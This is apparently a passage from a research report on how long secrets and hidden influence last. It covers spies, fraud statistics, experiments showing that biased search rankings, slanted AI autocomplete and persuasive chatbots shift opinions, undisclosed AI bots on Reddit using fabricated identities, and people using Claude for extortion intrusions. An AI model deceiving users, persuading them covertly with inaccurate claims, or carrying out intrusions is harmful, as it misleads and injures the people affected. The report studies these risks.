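CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk, citing people familiar with the matter. Officials quoted in a Reuters story, published by The Straits Times as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, said instead that the order came from inside the White House. Musk said the military and ultimately the president set any limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no directive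 and pointed to SpaceX's terms of service, while President Trump said he would like to find out who gave the order. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, asked SpaceX whether it had acted on its own. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who is leading another inquiry, has given the company until 4 January 2027 to produce records it had not handed over by late November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026). The restriction was widely noticed and only a few people could have ordered it, but two congressional committees and a president have not publicly established who did.

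### How the cases compare

The table sets out each case by reach, concealment and duration, and adds who else knew.

| Person | Reach | Concealment | Duration | Who else knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robert Hanssen | Dozens of sources exposed, at least three of them executed | The FBI searched for years and suspected the wrong man | Secret for 21 years; deaths irreversible | Handlers, who lacked his name; his wife and a priest, in part |
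| Ana Montes | Secrets passed to Cuba; some influence on US policy, of unknown size | Under suspicion from about 1994, without proof | Secret for about 16 years | Cuban handlers |
| Bernard Madoff | About $20 billion in real losses | Some five SEC inquiries missed it | Secret for 20 years or so; lasting losses | Several employees |
| Don Poldermans | Surgical guidelines in Europe and America | Committees relied on published results | Secret for some years; guidelines outlasted his dismissal | No one, as far as is known |
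| Joachim Boldt | At least 88 studies; harm to patients disputed | Warnings from 2004 had little effect | Secret for at least six years after the first warning | No one, as far as is known |
| Zhemao | About 200 articles; number of readers unknown | Open to any reader, but nobody checked | Secret for 12 years; some errors may survive | Probably no one |
| "Jia Tan" | Almost none achieved; potentially very large | Any programmer could inspect the project | Backdoor secret for five weeks; identity still unknown | Unknown, possibly a team |
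| Barre Seid | $1.6 billion; political effect unknown | Legal secrecy; few people looking | Secret for about two years; the money may last decades | Leo, and presumably lawyers |
| Elon Musk (2022, as reported) | At least 100 terminals; one failed encirclement | Outage visible, cause hidden | Order secret for almost three years; effect brief | SpaceX staff |

Hanssen ranks above Zhemao on every measure, since he did far more damage and stayed hidden longer even though people were actively looking for him. Most other pairs, such as Hanssen and Madoff, can't be clearly ranked.

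No one in the table clearly combined all four of large reach, long secrecy, lasting effects and working entirely alone. Zhemao probably worked alone but affected little that mattered. Hanssen and Montes needed a foreign government to receive what they stole, and Madoff needed staff to print false statements. Poldermans and Boldt come closest, if their co-authors knew nothing, because their findings may have affected the care of very many patients for years. Someone who managed all four might never have been discovered, and so would not appear in the table.

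Nearly all of these individuals relied on people who did not understand what they were taking part in. Surgeons prescribed beta-blockers in good faith, and investors recommended Madoff to their friends. The Starlink engineers are an exception. They knew what they were switching off and did it because the order came from the head of their company.

Checking was weak even where it would have been easy. One enquiry to a clearing agency would have exposed Madoff, and a reader with access to Zhemao's references could have exposed her in an afternoon. The FBI and the SEC had reason to look but failed for years, while a novelist found Zhemao and an engineer found Jia Tan, both by accident. Seid did not depend on weak checking, because the law let him keep his gift private.

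Most of these people could also use their influence for only one purpose. Poldermans could change how doctors used one class of drug, and Zhemao could not have turned her influence over accounts of medieval Tver into money or votes. Power in Weber's sense is more general. The xz backdoor might have given Jia Tan that kind of power, but it lasted five weeks. Musk has wide-ranging power through his satellites, but he built it in public, with thousands of employees.

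## What counted records of fraud, spying and lone attacks show

Hanssen, Madoff and the others became well known largely because they went on for so long or did so much harm, so they are a poor guide to how long a secret usually lasts. Researchers have also counted hundreds or thousands of more ordinary cases. These counts leave out everyone who was never caught, but they show how long it usually took to discover the rest.

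### Workplace fraud

The largest collection comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The table breaks the cases down by the number of people involved and the main perpetrator's rank.

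| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two people | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more people | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

The median fraud lasted as long with accomplices as without them. If leaks by confidants were the main danger, as in Grimes's formula, frauds by three or more people should have come to light sooner. They should also have attracted more attention from outsiders, because they took money about six times as fast as frauds by one person. Something must have offset both effects, and ACFE suggests that people who work together can get around controls more easily. For example, a rule that one employee must approve another's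 payments does not work if both are stealing.

Rank mattered much more. Frauds by owners and executives lasted almost three times as long as those by ordinary employees and cost over nine times as much. An executive can often overrule the people who are supposed to check the accounts. Even after detecting a fraud, organisations left 12% of owners and executives unpunished, compared with 2% of employees.

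Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by management 13%. External auditors found about 2%, and confessions exposed about 1%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. ACFE doesn't record whether informants were involved in the fraud or only noticed it from outside, so we can't tell how many tips were leaks. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found a similar pattern in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection depended more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on investors, auditors and the SEC.

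The way ACFE collects its cases affects the figures. It asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which pushes up the losses and probably the durations, since frauds that last longer cost more. It accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

### How rare a ten-year secret is

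If every fraud had the same chance of discovery each year, a median of 12 months would mean that half survived the first year, half of those survived the second, and so on. About one in a thousand, or (1/2)^10, would last ten years, and about one in a million would last twenty. The yearly rate of outside discovery, written earlier as d, would be ln 2, or about 0.69, which is about seven times the 0.1 assumed there for illustration.

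Under that assumption, a fraud lasting about 20 years, as Madoff's did, would be extremely unlikely. ACFE would not have counted Madoff, because he stole from his clients rather than his employer, but the cases it did count also depart from the assumption. The table compares the two.

| Time since the fraud began | Still undetected in ACFE's cases | Expected if every fraud had the same chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
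| 6 months | 67% | 71% |
| 1 year | 44% | 50% |
| 2 years | 22% | 25% |
| 3 years | 13% | 13% |
| 4 years | 9% | 6% |
| 5 years | 5% | 3% |

Investigators found 56% of the frauds within a year. From the third year to the fifth, they found only about 39% of the remaining frauds each year. The most likely reason is that careless frauds are found early, so those left are increasingly the work of people who are careful, senior or lucky.

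Rank alone makes a large difference to the odds of a long fraud. If each rank had its own constant rate of discovery, 1 in 33,000 frauds by employees would last ten years, compared with 1 in 380 by managers and 1 in 37 by owners or executives. Averaged over ACFE's mix of cases, the odds are about 1 in 185, more than five times as high as the single rate implies. The odds of a twenty-year fraud by an executive would be about 1 in 1,400 instead of one in a million. These figures are only rough, because they extend the medians well beyond the range in which most of the cases fall. Still, they suggest that frauds like Madoff's are rare but not wildly improbable, and that a person's position predicts how long a fraud will last better than the average for all frauds does.

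### American spies

The Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Defense Department, keeps a database of Americans who spied against their country. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) analysed 150 of them. The table gives the number of people in each category.

| | Alone | In a pair | In a group of three or more |
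| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All spies | 86 | 39 | 25 |
| Stopped before passing any information | 27 | 7 | 5 |
| Spied for less than a year | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| Spied for one to five years | 20 | 19 | 10 |
| Spied for five years or more | 16 | 7 | 9 |

More than half of the spies acted alone, and the authorities stopped almost a third of these before they had passed anything on. Of the 25 spies who worked in groups, 9 lasted five years or more, compared with 16 of the 86 lone spies. That looks like the reverse of what a leak model predicts.

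The comparison is weaker than it looks because PERSEREC counts each member of a ring separately, and the 25 people belonged to only eight rings. Two of these, led by Clyde Conrad and John Walker, account for 11 of the 25. A ring may also be large because it has had longer to recruit. Conrad, a soldier in West Germany, began to recruit paid sources after he retired from the army and lost access to documents. If the authorities had caught him earlier, PERSEREC might have recorded him as a lone spy.

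Lone spies also tended to start in a riskier way. About three-quarters of them volunteered, often by approaching a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies of countries likely to seek American secrets. All but one of the Americans whom a foreign intelligence service recruited managed to pass information, so much of the danger to a spy lay in finding someone to take the secrets. Even the spies PERSEREC classed as lone were seldom strictly alone, because a successful spy has a recipient who knows about the spying.

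Spies seem to have become less likely to be caught the longer they spied, as was true of fraud. Of the 59 lone spies who passed information, 39% lasted less than a year. After that, an estimated 18% of the remainder stopped each year. But these figures measure how long people spied, and someone who quit voluntarily may have kept the secret for many more years before being arrested.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the database to 209 people and grouped them by when they began spying. Of those who started between 1947 and 1979, 37% spied for five years or more. The share fell to 26% for those who started in the 1980s and 18% from 1990 onwards. Herbig calls this decline heartening for counterespionage, and better detection may well be part of the reason for it.

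Part of the decline, however, must come from how the groups are defined. A person who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and a careful one who began in 2000 might still have been spying undetected when the study ended. Spies in the earliest group had at least 36 years to be found out. Herbig notes that some spies from earlier decades came to light only after PERSEREC's previous report in 2008. The recent group also includes more people who committed offences other than classic espionage, such as leaking to the press or breaking export controls.

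The database depends on what the government chooses to make public. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of the threefold rise in known cases in the 1980s to a change in prosecution policy, and they acknowledge that other cases remain classified. The count also depends on how spying is defined. Herbig lists 67 Americans who began spying from 1990 onwards, whereas Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, counted 1,485 identified spies in the United States between 1990 and 2019, including foreigners and people who stole commercial secrets. Routine checks contributed little, and at least six of the spies in the 2002 study passed security screening while they were spying.

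### Lone attackers and the people around them

People who plan violence by themselves come closer to acting strictly alone, because they need no customer. The FBI reviewed 52 terrorist attacks by lone offenders that took place in the United States between 1972 and 2015, according to the Department of Justice's *Lone Offender*. Of these attacks, 33 were fatal, and they killed 258 people in total. In a quarter of the 52 cases, at least one other person knew about the planning or preparation, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. As far as the FBI could establish, nobody else knew in the remaining cases.

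The attackers were far less discreet about their opinions. Some 96% produced writings or videos meant for other people to see, and 83% had previously been hostile or aggressive, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019). UPI (2019) reports that in most cases relatives, acquaintances or online contacts had a chance to notice something. But the only characteristic the FBI's profilers found in every attacker was being male, and they said no checklist could identify future attackers.

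Other figures for how often people knew are higher. JISS (2025), an Israeli research institute, reports that 64% of lone attackers had family or friends who knew of their plans. In a study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, other people generally knew about the terrorist's grievance, extremist views or intention to use violence. *Scattered Attacks* describes a recurrent finding that most lone actors are "not that alone", since many have personal ties to radical networks.

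Some of the gap between 25% and 64% probably exists because the two figures count different things. A man's brother may hear him make a threat without learning that he has bought explosives. The FBI's 25% also probably understates how often people who plan an attack let someone else find out, because the FBI studied only attacks that took place, which leaves out plots that a friend reported in time.

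Terrorists are also a poor model for someone who wants to stay hidden, because most of them want an audience. Their cases are more useful for understanding quick, irreversible acts. In these 52 cases, the hints and warnings that other people saw did not prevent the attack.

### The frauds nobody finds

None of these collections can show how many cases went undiscovered. For one kind of fraud, the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen made an estimate possible. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen at the time, and all had to find a new auditor. The new auditors, along with regulators, investors and journalists, began examining these companies much more closely, as the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* explains.

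Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used this sudden scrutiny as a natural experiment. Let F be the share of companies that commit fraud and c the chance that a fraud is exposed under ordinary conditions. Among companies with other auditors, the share exposed is F × c. If the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed every fraud, the share exposed among them is F. Dividing the first share by the second gives c, without needing to know F. For example, if 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of former Andersen clients are exposed, c is one third, so two in three frauds normally stay hidden.

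The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They chose the first date so that fear of the new scrutiny could not have deterred the misconduct. Their estimates of c ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on whether they counted frauds that auditors exposed, corrected accounts, shareholder lawsuits or enforcement actions by the SEC. Their best estimate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. They concluded that in an average year about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud, which mainly means misleading investors.

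The method assumes that the scrutiny exposed every fraud and that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. The first assumption is surely false, but it makes the estimate cautious, because any fraud that still escaped would make the true value of c lower. The second is riskier. If Andersen's clients had been more dishonest, some of the extra exposures would reflect extra fraud, and c would be higher than the estimate. The economists checked eight indicators of fraud from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Exposures were also about equally common in the two groups from 2004 to 2006. This is evidence that the scrutiny didn't just bring forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, because then the former Andersen clients should have had fewer exposures in those years.

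It is also hard to tell what counts as fraud, because companies almost always settle such cases out of court without anyone proving intent. A nervous new auditor might also insist on correcting accounts that were aggressive but not fraudulent, which would make hidden fraud look more common than it is.

If two-thirds of workplace frauds also went undetected, ACFE's median of 12 months would describe only the third that were detected. There would be no median for all frauds, because more than half would never be detected. Nobody has shown that the same share applies to theft by a single employee, let alone to spying. A large company publishes accounts and has shareholders who can sue, so its frauds may be easier to find than most secrets. But a fraud in its accounts usually involves several managers, who can protect one another. The estimate also does not show whether the hidden frauds were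 larger or lasted longer than the known ones.

### How much one visible ruler matters

National leaders, who act in full view, offer a comparison with people who hide. Economists have tried to measure how much difference a single leader makes. They can't simply compare economic growth under different leaders, because the economy also affects who stays in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less common when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession.

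Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths should be unrelated to the economy. The two economists combined data on all national leaders since the Second World War with international statistics on growth, according to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*. Growth changed more around these deaths than at other times, which should not happen if leaders made no difference. The effect was strongest in autocracies with few constraints on the leader's power.

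Later work makes it harder to say which leaders mattered. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. *Leader Value Added* also gives the size of the effect that Jones and Olken had found, with a standard deviation across leaders of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. After ten years, a leader one standard deviation above average would leave the economy about 16% larger than an average leader would. The two results are compatible, because growth varies so much from year to year that a real effect of this size is hard to distinguish from luck in any one leader's record.

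Changes in growth after rulers die come close to measuring power in Dahl's sense, but capture only part of it. The successor inherits the same ministries and often the same supporters, and a ruler can start a war or imprison opponents without much effect on growth. Even so, an autocrat who commands a state typically shifts growth by one or two percentage points, and someone with no office or staff would presumably find it hard to do as much by ordinary means. Economists can't run the same test on hidden advisers, because they would need to know who the advisers were and when they died.

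## Experiments on influence that people do not notice

Researchers can measure hidden influence more easily when they create it themselves. They randomly assign what each participant sees, then compare the groups. Most of these experiments concern search engines, writing software, chatbots and social media feeds, where one company often controls what a great many people see.

### Biased search rankings

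People click mostly on the first few search results, so whoever orders the results can favour one side without inventing or deleting anything. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in five experiments published in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In the first four, Americans said whom they would vote for in Australia's 2010 election, Julia Gillard or Tony Abbott. These were the main candidates, and most participants barely knew them. Participants then used a mock search engine for five to ten minutes on average and chose again. The search engine gave everyone the same 30 real web pages, but it listed those favouring Gillard first for one group, those favouring Abbott first for another, and a mixture for a control group.

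The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 general election and used undecided voters who knew the three candidates well. It had no neutral group.

Epstein and Robertson reported their results as "vote manipulation power" (VMP), the percentage increase in the number of people who supported the candidate favoured by the ranking they saw. In the fourth experiment, 1,400 people saw a biased ranking. Before searching, 701 of them supported the favoured candidate, and afterwards 961 did. The increase of 260 gives a VMP of 37.1%, but it is only 18.6% of the 1,400 people. The table gives both figures for each experiment.

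| Experiment | Participants | VMP | Net gain, as a share of those who saw a biased ranking | Showed no awareness of the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. One US city, bias not masked | 102 | 48.4% | 22% | 75% |
| 2. One US city, light mask | 102 | 63.3% | 28% | 85% |
| 3. One US city, stronger mask | 102 | 36.7% | 16% | 100% |
| 4. All US states, stronger mask | 2,100 | 37.1% | 19% | 91.4% |
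| 5. India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6% | 99.5% |

To mask the bias, the researchers moved one result that favoured the other candidate into fourth place on the first page, or third place for a stronger mask.

In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig argues that the measure exaggerates the effect, and that the Indian rankings moved only 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate. She also traces two figures that newspapers often repeated. The claim that rankings can shift "20% or more" of undecided voters depends on omitting the Indian participants who turned against the favoured candidate. The 80% figure comes from one of many small subgroups, and a researcher who checks enough subgroups will find a striking result by chance. Both criticisms are sound, but they still leave a real effect of a few percentage points among voters during an actual campaign.

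The share of people counted as unaware is probably too high as well. Epstein and Robertson asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered people, because a question about bias would have suggested it to them. They acknowledge that their question probably missed some people who had noticed. In the fourth experiment, the 120 people who did notice moved slightly more towards the favoured candidate than the rest, with a VMP of 45.0% against 36.3%, but the group is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

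In a replication with 3,600 people in 39 countries, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, measured a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 39.0% using Britain's 2015 election. A banner warning users of the bias reduced it to 22.1%, and labels on each result to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, found increases of 18% to 31% on questions such as whether fracking is dangerous, among people without strong views. In their experiment on artificial intelligence, which had no mask, 38.2% noticed the bias.

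Epstein took part in all of these studies, so independent results are especially useful. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an independent study, tested AI search answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Slanted answers strongly affected people's attitudes to this voting system, and a flattering tone had a separate, smaller effect.

Nobody knows how long the effect of a biased ranking lasts. The 2015 paper says it may be brief but predicts that repetition will strengthen it. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* offers some support for that prediction, since VMP rose from 14.3% after one biased search to 22.6% after three.

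### Writing assistants with a slant

Autocomplete software suggests words while a person is still working out what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

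*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI assistant's position, and most did not realise that its suggestions were biased. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The results appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

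Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale's range. The shift occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Warnings about possible bias made little difference, whereas Epstein's warnings had weakened the effect of biased rankings. One reason may be that his banner named the candidate the ranking favoured, while a general warning leaves users to find the bias themselves.

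*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might work. People are more convinced by arguments they have developed themselves, and someone who expands on a suggested idea may come to treat it as their own. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, influence through autocomplete is unusually hard to notice, because writers remember doing the thinking themselves.

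These experiments are good evidence that slanted suggestions can influence people without their noticing. But they measured attitudes after a single writing task, so they are weak evidence about lasting changes of mind. Someone who uses the same assistant every day would get far more suggestions, but would also have more chances to notice a pattern.

### Chatbots that argue a case

A chatbot that argues openly is less hidden than a biased ranking, but its user may not know who chose its position or whether its facts are true. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which a model argued for one of the country's two leading candidates. The conversations had only three to five rounds, but they changed people's preferences more than political advertising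 typically does, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model persuasive by testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model further for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Whoever can retrain a model or rewrite its instructions therefore controls the most powerful means of persuasion the study found.

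Later experiments compared newer models with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with an unrelated chat.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
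| --- | --- |
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to spot the false claims, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

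The AI also changed what people did with their own money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and conversations with the AI raised it by about 21p. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

Changes in opinions about policy lasted a little longer. When the researchers contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had disappeared. An effect of 1.9 points from one conversation months earlier is small but surprising. It is an average shift on a scale of agreement, so it doesn't mean that 1.9% of people changed their vote.

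### Social media feeds

Participants in the experiments above used a tool for minutes, usually for pay. Field experiments on X (formerly Twitter) studied people on their own accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users in the summer of 2023 to one of two feeds for about seven weeks. One showed posts from accounts they followed, in chronological order, and the other was X's algorithmic feed, which adds and reorders posts. The main results cover 4,965 people.

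Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several measures. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelenskyy positively. Their party identification and their hostility to the other party did not change.

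Switching the algorithm off had no comparable opposite effect. New users of the algorithm began following conservative activists whose posts it promoted, and people who leave the algorithmic feed still see posts from the accounts they follow. This may explain why an earlier experiment that switched off algorithms on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effects.

The evidence for the shift is weaker than the total sample size suggests. Only about 1,200 participants were using the chronological feed at the start, and they had chosen it, so they may react differently from other users. The confidence intervals are also wide, from about 1 to 9 points for Republican priorities. The platform may also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone.

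The participants knew which feed they had, but X did not tell them what its algorithm promoted. The algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and favoured conservative posts. The experiment does not establish that anyone intended this. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm prioritised right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

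Gauthier and colleagues describe a separate experiment, published in 2025, in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's feed. Moving these posts affected how people felt about the opposing party, which replacing the whole feed had not done. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, but they did need people to install the extension, whereas a platform can reorder every user's feed by itself.

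### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

A University of Zurich team tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users did not know they were in an experiment. The team's bots made more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 9to5Mac reports that, according to the moderators, the researchers also tried to work out users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

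Neither Reddit nor the moderators knew about the experiment in advance. The moderators complained to the university that the bots had deceived people who never agreed to take part, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum instead (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

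The case is better evidence about concealment than about how well the comments persuaded anyone, because the researchers decided not to publish their results. A small team posted in a forum devoted to careful argument, using invented life stories that readers could not easily check, and its comments passed as those of ordinary users. An experiment with informed consent can't fully reproduce those conditions, because volunteers at least know that someone is studying them.

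### From a shift in opinion to votes

Epstein and Robertson proposed a formula for the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn in a race between two candidates:

W = i × u × VMP.

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those who are undecided. If 80% of voters have access, 10% of those are undecided, and VMP is 25%, then W is 2% of the vote.

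Zweig objects that the paper wrongly describes VMP as the share of undecided voters who can be swayed. She is right about the description, but the formula still works if undecided voters start out evenly split. With a VMP of 25%, the favoured candidate's support among them rises from 50% to 62.5%, so only 12.5% of them have switched. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it, so the margin becomes 25 points.

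The formula assumes that the effect lasts until people vote and that nobody counters it. A fuller version multiplies the number of voters by five shares: those the channel reaches, those of them who are undecided, those who switch, the part of the effect that lasts, and the part that survives opposing messages. Doubling the result gives the change in margin. The table applies this to an election with 10 million voters.

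| Assumption | Cautious | Middle | Epstein and Robertson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voters the channel reaches | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Undecided among them | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Undecided voters who switch | 3.6% | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| Effect that lasts until the vote | 15% | 50% | 100% |
| Effect left after opposing messages | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Votes switched | 540 | 5,400 | 100,000 |
| Change in margin | 1,080 votes (0.01%) | 10,800 votes (0.11%) | 200,000 votes (2%) |

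The 3.6% comes from the Indian experiment, although that had three candidates instead of two. The 15% is close to what remained of the AI's effect on policy views after 5 to 10 months. The other figures in the first two columns are guesses. Epstein and Robertson give the margin in Australia's 2010 election as 0.24%, or 24,000 votes out of 10 million. The effect would be too small to reverse that result under the middle assumptions, but easily large enough under Epstein and Robertson's.

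Sceptics have good reasons to prefer the lower figures. The net gain from a biased ranking fell from 19% with unfamiliar candidates to 3.6% during a real campaign. In the fourth experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew them well. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* adds that many voters don't use search engines to research candidates, and that the effect may vary among undecided voters. Outside the laboratory, few voters will discuss policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes, the median in the 2026 experiments, unless someone pays them.

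The reply to the sceptics is that even a small effect can change many votes when a channel has hundreds of millions of users. If one in a thousand of 200 million users votes differently, that is 200,000 people. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that for mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. If so, a clever chatbot with few users is less of a threat, as the sceptics say, but control of a popular channel is more valuable. A secretly altered search ranking is also harder to counter than an advertisement, because opponents can't respond to something they don't know about. Epstein and Li put one company's share of searches outside mainland China at about 92%. The results on X also show that political views can shift during ordinary use, even when people have other sources of information.

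Small effects of this kind could decide close elections, but they are an unreliable way to gain lasting power. A manipulator would have to predict which elections will be close, and rivals might gain more votes from a scandal or a strong campaign in the same week. An unknown individual would also first have to gain control of a channel that people already use.

Experts disagree about whether outsiders could detect such a scheme. Epstein and Robertson think regulators would find it nearly impossible, because a company could show biased rankings only to the voters most likely to respond. The rankings also vanish once the user has seen them, unless someone saves a copy. However, Gauthier and colleagues detected the slant in X's feed without the company's help by asking several hundred participants to save the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Repeated sampling could expose a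 widespread bias, but it might miss one aimed at a few thousand voters. Proving that a bias was intentional would require evidence from inside the company.

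## Individuals who have used or steered deployed AI systems

Experiments show that a slanted tool can change opinions, but not whether anyone would build one in secret or how long the secret would last. Incidents with AI systems in everyday use provide some evidence on those two questions. Some of the people involved had only the access any customer has, and could ask a model to write software or news stories, while others controlled a system and could change the answers everyone else received.

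### Outsiders who did the work of a team

In 2025 a criminal used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The criminal appears to have attacked at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Most demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Claude carried out much of the intrusion itself and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a criminal team. It banned the accounts, but doesn't say how it first noticed them or whether any victims paid.

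A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counts 42 targets and says the activist broke into at least 14 of them. In one theft, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Working alone, the activist also built a search service on the dark web where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. The campaign ran for a month on access stolen from Anthropic's paying customers, so it looked like their activity.

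Anthropic attributes each of the operations below to one person.

| Operator | Scale | Known effect | Apparent sponsor | How Anthropic found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extortionist | At least 17 organisations | Sensitive data stolen; payments unknown | None known | Not stated |
| French-speaking activist | 42 targets | Access to at least 14 | None known | Not stated |
| Fake-news producer in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on three platforms; no sign of a wider audience | None found | Own investigation |
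| Political marketer in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | Reached no real audience | Unknown | Tip from OpenAI |
| Operator linked to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 300 fake accounts | Unconfirmed | UAE officials | Own investigation |
| Consultant in Mali | Surveillance of about 25 million SIM cards | System deployed | Mali's intelligence service | Not stated |

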